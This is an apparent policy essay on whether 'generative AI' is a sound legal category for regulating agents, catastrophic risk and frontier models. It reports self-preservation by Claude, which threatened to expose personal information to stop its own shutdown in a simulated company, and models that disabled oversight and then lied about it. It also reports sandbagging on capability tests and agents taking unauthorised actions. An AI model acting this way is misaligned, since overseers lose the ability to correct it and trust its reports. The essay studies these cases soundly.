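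An agent can perform badly without meeting any of the Act's stricter tests. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but a supermarket's purchasing agent with the same weaknesses would also fall outside the high-risk category, because buying stock is not a listed use.

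The classification is least certain for general-purpose agents. Whether a system is high-risk depends partly on its intended purpose, and Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a provider can avoid the category simply by describing that purpose narrowly. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

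The draft is stricter than Colorado's exemption for chatbots. It could also classify a very large number of office assistants as high-risk, since most of them can rank job applicants if asked. Providers would then have to meet the high-risk duties or restrict what their products do.

A new task can also change an agent's classification. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a document summariser that a company connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. That company takes on the provider's duties, as does an employer who turns a chatbot into a hiring tool. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then supply documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

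This arrangement assumes that a person decides to change the purpose. Suppose a manager tells a general office agent to find someone to cover Friday's shift. The agent opens the attendance records, ranks the staff by reliability and assigns the shift to the person ranked highest. Allocating work on the basis of individual behaviour is a high-risk use under Annex III, but neither the manager nor the provider chose that method, which the agent used as a step towards a harmless goal.

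Even when an agent is clearly high-risk, the required tests may not measure what matters. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and consistency. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these terms suit a credit score or an image classifier better than a long task with many acceptable solutions. Accuracy on single steps can also overstate how often an agent completes a whole task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any error spoils the result, it will complete a 20-step task only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. Real agents often notice and correct their mistakes, which raises this rate, but they cannot always undo a payment or restore a deleted file.

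### Defining an agent

Osmond and Jego compared eleven definitions of agentic AI, mostly from public bodies, with the technical documentation of six developers. They found no widely adopted, binding legal definition. Four faults recur in the definitions. Many describe agents in terms of human reasoning, some treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and others confuse stored text with learning. Two European texts, from the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Commission, reserve the term "agentic AI" for groups of cooperating agents, which would exclude a single agent that could delete a company's entire database.

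Osmond and Jego's criticism of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, bears most directly on generative AI. The G7's principles for "advanced AI" cover the most advanced foundation models and generative systems. They object that a very capable model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model that can write to a database in a loop has a great deal of it. The G7's category is therefore both too broad and too narrow if systems are judged by their power to act.

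Osmond and Jego are less convincing when they reject degrees of autonomy altogether. The loop is a real technical boundary, but the hotel's agent is in a loop whether or not it waits for confirmation, and the number of wrong changes differed tenfold between the two cases. Their proposed definition also describes agents as "perceiving context" and "planning", which is close to the language they criticise in others.

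Singapore has gone further than most governments in writing guidance specifically for agents. Osmond and Jego examine only its general framework of 2020, which describes systems that act without human oversight as "human-out-of-the-loop". In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the whole system, and inform and train its users. It also advises them to consider, when assessing risk, whether the agent can change data or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible.

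Applied to the hotel, this advice would distinguish between the four rows of the table, which a rule about generated text cannot do. It would work equally well for the version of the agent that uses a classifier. But the framework is voluntary and relies on companies to judge how risky their own agents are. An organisation that underestimates what its agent might attempt, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did, could follow the advice and still grant too much access.

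### Whether rules for models reach agents

A law on generative AI will cover nearly all of today's agents, because developers build them on models that generate text. The usual duties under such a law, including labels, content rules and summaries of training data, mostly do not address what agents do. A company could therefore comply with all of them and still release an agent that cancels the wrong bookings.

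Defenders of the category can answer that it also leads to stronger duties. A model is useful as an agent largely because it can generate language, which lets it call almost any tool described to it in words. A law that covers language models therefore covers the component that most agents share. A few companies make those models, and one improvement to a model can benefit thousands of products. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that some safeguards, such as preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better in the model than in each agent separately.

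The EU requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to do so. Under the code, evaluators test a model with tools and the software that turns it into an agent, instead of relying on its answers to single questions. They must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If a provider finds a risk unacceptable, it must restrict the model or hold it back until further safeguards are in place.

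Such tests can reveal behaviour that a questionnaire would miss. In an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The threat was generated text, but labelling it as such would not have made it less coercive. A developer who sees this result before release can retrain the model or limit its access.

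This is a good answer to the claim that rules for models ignore agents, but it is only a partial defence of the generative category, because the evaluation duties depend on a model's generality and capability, not on its output. The G7 problem also remains, since a smaller model with access to a payment system may be well below the threshold for systemic risk. A model's developer also cannot test it with every set of tools that customers will later add. For these reasons, Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to move towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and connects them to other systems.

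Timing also makes agents difficult to regulate. The Medicare breach happened inside OpenAI, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. However, the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it still pays attention to developers whose models fall outside the definition. Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Many of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed happened during tests, so a rule that requires realistic tests of agents should also require those tests to be isolated.

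### Agents without a language model

Some of the most consequential agents, such as self-driving cars, are not language models. A self-driving car's software runs a loop much like the hotel's, in which it identifies the objects around the car, predicts their movements, chooses a speed and direction, and then observes the result. Identifying objects is a standard job for a classifier, and the whole system outputs steering and braking.

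In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The software's errors contributed directly to her death, but no rule about generated content would have applied to them.

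Trading systems can act too fast for anyone to approve each decision. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended stock orders and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. That software followed fixed rules and would probably not count as AI under most current laws, but a trading system that learned from data could fail in the same way.

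Systems that only drive or only trade do not fit the Commission's description of a typical agent, because they are not general-purpose, but they do fit its broader description of something that takes in information and acts on its environment. The AI Act leaves vehicles largely to the EU's rules on vehicle approval. Its list of high-risk uses does not include trading, and financial law covers trading algorithms instead. Since 2018, EU rules have defined algorithmic trading by what the software does, which is to decide the details of orders with little or no human intervention. Firms must test such systems, limit the orders they can send, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

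These rules would still apply if a firm replaced its trading model with a language model that placed orders through tool calls. The new system would be generative, but it could send the same order and lose the same amount of money. A law on generated text would at most require the firm to mark the order as AI-generated, and only the exchange's computers would read the order.

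## Whether generative systems are the source of catastrophic risk

Knight Capital's trading software nearly destroyed one firm. Catastrophic risk concerns far larger harms, such as mass casualties, very large damage or a loss of human control over AI. As with a nuclear meltdown, lawsuits would come too late, so even people who would normally regulate uses may accept controls on the technology itself. An argument for making generative AI the target of those controls runs as follows:

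1. An AI system can contribute to a catastrophe only if it is highly capable across many fields.
2. At present, only large generative models are.
3. A law on generative AI therefore covers the dangerous systems, which makes "generative" a fair proxy for catastrophic risk.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), the published version of Wang and Barocas's paper, treats catastrophic harm as a risk of general-purpose AI but not of task-specific AI. It acknowledges that task-specific systems have long played a role in surveillance and intelligence work, but argues that a general-purpose model could draw together a vast literature and help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Schwab and colleagues likewise write that narrow systems don't carry the risks of weapons assistance, offensive hacking or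 resistance to shutdown.

Breadth matters because a mass-casualty attack would be a long project requiring several kinds of expertise. A narrow tool helps with one part of the project, and only if the user already knows how to operate it and interpret the result. A general model can answer questions about any part in plain language.

### What the main assessments cover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence, written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because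 they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

Strong test scores don't show how much a model would help a real attacker. Researchers measure that help with uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, usually on harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for an attack. Bengio and colleagues report that a recent study found substantial help, while earlier ones found little or none. The earlier studies were small, and their participants may not have been typical. All of this evidence predates December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so it probably understates what they can do now.

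Experts disagree most about loss of control. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes that policymakers have no shared understanding of the term "loss of control", although it appears in a Californian statute, a US Senate bill and the EU's code of practice.

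The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It defines both weapons risk and cyber offence partly as making attacks significantly easier for malicious actors. The fourth risk, harmful manipulation, is strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

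These sources are good evidence that broad, capable models could contribute to a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that only such models could. Bengio and colleagues set out to review general-purpose AI, so they had no reason to look for catastrophic risks in other systems. The code of practice has the same limit, because the AI Act defines systemic risk only for general-purpose models.

Neither source equates "general-purpose" with "generative". Bengio and colleagues count robot controllers and models that predict the structure of biological molecules as general-purpose AI, alongside chatbots and image generators. The code of practice lists 14 capabilities that can lead to systemic risk, including planning far ahead, using tools, evading oversight and controlling physical systems. Generating content is not itself on the list, although a model would need to generate something to manipulate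 people.

### Generators with no path to catastrophe

Most generative systems are far less capable than frontier models. A music generator can infringe copyright or imitate a singer, but it could not plausibly cause mass casualties, and neither could a program that draws cartoon avatars or a small language model that suggests email replies.

Unlike the avatar program, the best video generators can't be dismissed as a possible source of catastrophe. A convincing fake of a president announcing a missile launch could do great harm during a military crisis, although governments have other ways to check such a claim. The danger would depend on the timing, the audience and the state of relations between the countries involved.

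This over-inclusion matters more than it would for a labelling rule, because the duties designed for catastrophic risk are much heavier. Under the code of practice, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and independent outside evaluators are generally expected to take part. Even a three-person company with a music generator would have to evaluate whether its system could help someone build a weapon.

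Legislators could solve this problem by covering only generative models above some threshold of capability or training compute. But the threshold alone would exclude the avatar program and the music generator. Adding the word "generative" would only exempt models above the threshold that did not count as generative. That exemption is harmless if no such model is dangerous.

### Models of DNA and proteins

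Calling a biological model a "predictor" or a "generator" doesn't reliably show whether it is discriminative or generative. Sequence generators, such as Evo 2, can write new stretches of DNA. Structure predictors, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, estimate the shapes of proteins and other molecules. AlphaFold 3 is also generative, because it produces those shapes by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators.

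Evo 2 also does both jobs. It learned by predicting the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next word, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. It therefore assigns a probability to any sequence, which researchers can use to judge a mutation:

score = log₁₀ p(mutated sequence) − log₁₀ p(normal sequence)

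A score of −3 means that the model assigns the mutated sequence one-thousandth the probability of the normal one. Such a mutation may well have damaged something that evolution tends to preserve. Researchers have used Evo 2 to score mutations this way in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. As in the spam filter, a generative model supplies the probabilities for a classification.

Designers often pair a generator, which proposes candidates, with a predictor, which selects those worth making. In a hypothetical drug design project, a generator proposes 1,000 proteins, of which 10 would work. The predictor selects 8 of those 10, but also 5% of the 990 that would fail, or about 50. The laboratory then tests about 58 proteins, and about one in seven works, compared with one in a hundred without the predictor.

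Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, used predictive models to guide Evo 2 in a similar way. They confirmed by experiment that the resulting DNA had the intended pattern of chromatin accessibility, which affects what genes a cell can use.

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues gave an early warning about such pairs in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company's software combined a molecule generator with a toxicity predictor, which normally steered the search away from toxic molecules. For a security conference, they made the software favour predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical warfare agents. The researchers did not make any of them.

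The danger came from combining the generator with the predictor. The generator would not have favoured poisons without the predictor's toxicity scores, and the predictor alone could only score molecules it was given. A law that covered only the generator would leave out the component that steered the search toward toxic molecules.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models would have trouble with Evo 2 for a different reason. NVIDIA, which helped develop the model, gives the size of its larger version as 40 billion parameters. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) puts its training data at about 9.3 trillion nucleotides. The usual estimate for language models then gives:

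6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is approximate because Evo 2 has a different design from most language models, but another comparison supports it. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that training Evo 2 took about twice as many operations as training ESM3, a protein model. ESM3's developers put its training at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Evo 2.

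| EU test | Does Evo 2 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²³ FLOP | Yes, by a factor of about 22 |
| Generates language, or images or video from text | No |
| Competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks | Arguable |
| Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | No, it would need about 4.5 times as much |

Evo 2 most likely fails the output test. The European Commission chose language for its versatility, and a model that writes only DNA can't hold a conversation. A lawyer might still argue that a string of DNA letters is text, since the Commission's guidelines count computer code as text.

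The Commission could still decide that Evo 2 is general-purpose because of its breadth. Bengio and colleagues classify both Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3 that way because people can adapt such models to many tasks. Even then, Evo 2's developers would have to assess weapons risk only if it also counted as a model with systemic risk, which would mean comparing it with the most advanced general-purpose models. That comparison would be a poor test of whether its genomic capabilities are dangerous, because Evo 2 can't write an essay or a computer program.

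Laws on generated content address this risk no better. Most list text, images, audio and video, and they usually require labels. Labels could have some value for biological models. Researchers have proposed watermarking the output of these models, which might help investigators trace a designed sequence, but a watermark would not prevent anyone from using the sequence.

### Safeguards and remaining barriers

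For now, most protection depends on developers. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. *Protein Set Transformer* describes similar precautions elsewhere. The AlphaFold 3 web server blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. The developers of ESM3-open, the public version of ESM3, filtered viruses and other listed dangerous agents from its training data.

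According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, leaving out data made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them. But that finding also implies that a developer with the missing data could build a more capable model, and outsiders can't easily assess a model trained on private or state-controlled data. The article therefore recommends that evaluators consider, before a model is released, what additional data might make possible.

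Brixi, Durrant and colleagues publicly released Evo 2's weights, code and training data. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes the model as the largest fully open biological AI model when it was first released in February 2025. Openness helps medical researchers, but also means no one can withdraw the model if a later evaluation finds a problem. Bengio and colleagues warn that many safeguards remain poorly tested and that users can remove them from open models.

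Other developers have taken fewer precautions. Webster and others, cited by Bengio and colleagues, rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about 14% of the best-performing tools were both open and had high potential for misuse. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3%.

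These figures concern potential misuse, not actual attacks. Designs from biological AI models often fail in the laboratory. Researchers have used one such model to generate a virus with a substantially new genome, which Bengio and colleagues consider the first whole genome designed by generative AI. The virus infected bacteria, not people. Anyone planning an attack would still need equipment, materials and practical skill.

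Wang and colleagues distinguish two dangers in biology. AI could lower the barrier for people without training, and it could help create pathogens worse than any in nature. Chatbots are the more obvious concern for the first danger because they can explain things to a novice, while specialised models matter more for the second because an expert could use them to do something new. Wang and colleagues think that AI may weaken controls on knowledge but that the physical barriers probably remain. Companies that make DNA for customers can strengthen those barriers by screening orders, whichever kind of model produced the design.

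Defenders of the generative category can point out that these dangers are beginning to merge. General-purpose agents can now operate specialised biological tools, and some tools have chat interfaces, so people with less training can use them. A safeguard in the language model could then block a request before it reached the tool. This is a good reason to regulate capable language models, but the safeguard would not stop an expert who runs the biological model directly.

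### Target selection and combat

Military systems challenge the argument more directly, because their users already have the means to kill on a large scale. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* used interviews with six intelligence officers to report on an Israeli system called Lavender. The officers said it scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They also said that the army knew that about 10% of these identifications were wrong, and that some officers spent around 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike.

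The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its software as tools for analysts. If the reported figures are correct, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. As the officers described it, Lavender had the same basic form as Amsterdam's welfare model, in that it scored people and officials decided what to do with each score.

Commanders chose the threshold, the amount of checking and the number of civilian deaths they would accept, and those decisions mattered at least as much as the model. But this system didn't need to generate content or have broad knowledge to contribute to deaths on a large scale, because the army supplied everything else. It is therefore also a counterexample to the premise that only broadly capable systems can contribute to a catastrophe.

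Systems that choose military actions can also work without generating content. Engineers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for the results. The program learns a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of choosing action a in situation s. In August 2020, a program that the American company Heron Systems had trained this way beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights.

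A program that plans a campaign would use the same method on longer sequences of decisions, with more chances for mistakes in the reward. Suppose a simulator awards one point for each enemy missile launcher destroyed and subtracts nothing for starting a war. A surprise attack that destroys 40 launchers scores 40, while a month of successful diplomacy scores 0. The program will recommend the attack, and a more capable program will find a better way to carry it out.

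The military examples refute the claim that only generative models could contribute to a catastrophe, but they have little bearing on civilian law. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so redrawing its category of generative or general-purpose AI would not bring Lavender within its scope. The examples therefore don't show that a civilian regulator should drop the category. A weaker objection to them is that the real source of danger is the weapon or the commander's order. That is partly true, but it applies equally to a chatbot, which can't harm anyone with a virus unless somebody makes the virus.

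### Whether the danger lies in pursuing goals

The dogfighting program generated no content, but it did pursue a goal. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, argues with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that goal-directed action by very capable AI is the main source of danger. (The *International AI Safety Report* covers a wider range of opinion and does not necessarily represent Bengio's own.)

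The argument starts from the observation that some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. A system that wants to win battles, make money or cure a disease will usually do better if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents anyone from changing its goal. A sufficiently capable agent could arrive at these aims while planning, without anyone programming them in, and could resist people who tried to correct it.

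Some laboratory results fit this account. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after being told to achieve a goal "at all costs", then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Schwab and colleagues add that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unauthorised action.

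These experiments can't show whether generation or goal-directed action is responsible, because the models did both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system an opportunity. Producing text or images is not among them, although today's agents use text to issue commands and deceive their overseers.

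Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without wanting anything from it. It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and an inference system would use those theories to answer questions. The system would keep several theories in play and weight each by its probability:

p(answer | question, data) = Σ p(answer | question, theory) · p(theory | data)

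Bengio also wants to use this system as a guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent proposes a change to a power grid, and the Scientist AI has two theories of how the grid works. Under the first, which has a probability of 90%, the change has a 0.1% chance of causing a blackout. Under the other, the chance is 30%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. If the operator had set a limit of 1%, the guardrail would block the change, even though the risk is below the limit under the more probable theory.

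This design separates generation from action more clearly than any current product. Its core is a generative model of the world, and it could answer in text.

| System | Generative? | Pursues goals in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI, as proposed | Yes | No |
| Dogfighting program | No, in the output sense | Yes, in a simulator |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes |
| Spam filter using logistic regression | No | No |

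A law on generative AI would probably cover the Scientist AI and leave out the dogfighting program. If Bengio is right about the source of the danger, such a law could burden a safer design while missing some of the systems that design is meant to replace.

Sceptics doubt that the separation would last. A user could ask the Scientist AI which action would most likely achieve a goal, use software to carry it out, report the result and ask again. This is the same loop the hotel agent uses, with a different model. Bengio and colleagues recognise that people could build agents from a non-agentic system, so their proposal also depends on controlling who can use the system and how.

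Commercial pressure is another problem. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), long before Bengio's proposal, that agents would outcompete systems that only give advice. A company that waits for a person to approve each step will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Agents can also choose which information to gather, which may make them better at learning. Using the Scientist AI as a guardrail is a partial answer because companies could keep their agents, but they would still face delay and cost each time it blocked an action.

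A third objection, from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), is that an accurate model of the world must also predict the agents in it. Someone who asks for the most likely text of a future research paper might receive what a dangerous AI would write. Predictions can also change events, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one. Bengio's response is to train the system to estimate probabilities and never to reward it for what happens after it answers. Argument alone is unlikely to resolve whether that would keep a very capable system free of goals, because this is partly an engineering question.

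Even a Scientist AI that worked exactly as intended could give an honest answer to someone planning an attack. Bengio and colleagues propose that it estimate the harm its answers could cause and withhold the dangerous ones. This safeguard addresses misuse, regardless of whether the system has goals. Goal-directed action explains loss of control better than it explains the other three risks in the code of practice. It explains much less of the weapons risk, because a person with a harmful goal may need only accurate answers from a system.

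## Other places to draw the line

Officials cannot reliably inspect a model for goals, so a rule based on goals would be hard to enforce. The main alternatives to a generative category use properties that are easier to check: what a system is for, how much computation its training took, what it can do in tests, what it can do without a person's approval, and which company made it. Legislators can also regulate without a category by making whoever causes harm pay for it.

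### Intended use

A use-based law can impose almost no duties when a model is used in a recipe app and strict ones when the same model is used in a hiring tool. The EU's list of high-risk uses works this way. Wang and colleagues make the best case for this approach, arguing that a model's technical features are a poor guide to harm. They also want regulators to look beyond the AI to the whole "risk chain" for a use and strengthen the constraints along it. For a designed virus, one such constraint lies with the company that makes the DNA.

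This approach works badly for harms that nobody intended. No developer sells a model for making nerve agents, and the AI agent in the Medicare breach had an ordinary research task. Schwab and colleagues point out that a general model's dangerous capabilities may not be visible in any single application. In the 20 jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement begins only after harm occurs. Some harm can be reversed then, as when an employer reconsiders a rejected applicant, but the release of a pathogen can't be.

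### Training compute in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines its subject in four steps:

1. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
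2. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.
3. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to.
4. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates.

The first step closely follows the definition that the European Parliament adopted in 2023 and the final AI Act dropped. It doesn't mention text or images. Under the second step, a company that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, even though neither stage would alone.

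Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect their model weights. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models.

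SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Most reportable incidents require actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably not have been reportable. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

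New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further by also covering distilled models, which developers train on a stronger model's outputs, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed an amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed the first version, including the "critical harm" test that Wang and Barocas had criticised, and adopted California's definitions.

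| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Threshold for large developers | More than $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | The same |
| Overseer | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
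| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |

New York also requires large developers to file details of their ownership and pay a share of the new office's costs. In both states, the civil penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must report incidents, but these provisions set no fine if it doesn't.

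AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois has already gone beyond disclosure alone. Its law, signed in July, is the first to require an annual independent audit of large developers' compliance, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

California is considering stricter rules too. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and agents that worked to defeat security protocols. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) reports that the order directed state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors inside companies and kill switches. The state announced its next steps on mandatory standards on 18 November. By early December,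 Governor Gavin Newsom was planning another order that would let agencies start preparing for new rules before the legislature passes them, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026).

### Whether compute still tracks danger

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the standard defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute generally produces a more capable model, and compute is easy to calculate and check. Training costs also rise with compute, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. Heim and Koessler admitted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and to base any safeguards on what they found.

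Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticized fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Newer small models often outperform older large ones because developers have better data and training methods, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. A fixed threshold would therefore soon be out of date. Hooker preferred one that changes as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

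Efficiency gains since then mostly support Hooker. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ operations of training takes about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's later models would also fall outside SB 53, although US government testers found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

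But the largest developers also benefit from these methods and use them to build even stronger models. Heim and Koessler's filter therefore still tends to catch a dangerous ability in the first models that have it, but misses it later, when cheaper models acquire it. Anthropic's Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, fits the first half of this pattern because it came from one of the best-funded developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how Mythos's restricted release in April 2026 led the White House to consider government review of the most capable systems before release.

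Computation at the time of use is a bigger problem for the defence. Reasoning models improve their answers by working for longer on each question, and a user can also run a model many times. If an attempt to exploit a software flaw has a one in five chance of success, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. An attacker can easily check whether an exploit works, so this improvement requires more computing but no more training. SB 53 counts the computing that developers use for the reinforcement learning that makes models reason, but not the computing that users add afterwards. Hooker had warned about such techniques, which also weaken her own moving threshold unless its other measures capture them.

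The threshold is becoming over-inclusive as well. No model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP when the Biden administration first used the figure in 2023. Maldonado cites projections of about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A compute threshold is defensible as a filter if someone keeps adjusting it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. This is slower than the EU's process, in which the European Commission can amend the thresholds itself.

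### Measured capability

A capability line would apply strict duties to any model that reached a dangerous level of capability in tests, whatever its size or output. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, define this line, and wants it updated as models improve. The EU already partly uses a capability line, through the Commission's power to designate models.

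Developers currently do most of the measuring. SB 53 lets each large developer define its own capability thresholds and decide how to test for them. CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but a June 2026 White House order kept the federal testing framework voluntary. CSIS found that legislators disagree on whether to require outside evaluators. California and New York both removed such a requirement before their laws were final, and California's new system of certified verifiers is voluntary. Among the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on what they find.

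The tests are also less precise than a legal threshold requires. Suppose a law applies to models that complete at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model completes 20 out of 50, or 40%. With so few tasks, its true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 54%. More tasks would narrow this range, but a low score would still be weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Evaluators can't easily rule out that someone with better tools or prompts will get better results from the model, or that the model underperforms when high scores would lead to restrictions, as some models have in experiments.

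Capability rules are also hard to apply, because nobody knows whether a rule covers a model until someone has tested it, and testing every model would be wasteful. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends using compute as the initial filter and capability evaluations as a complement, which is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed.

### Autonomy and access to tools

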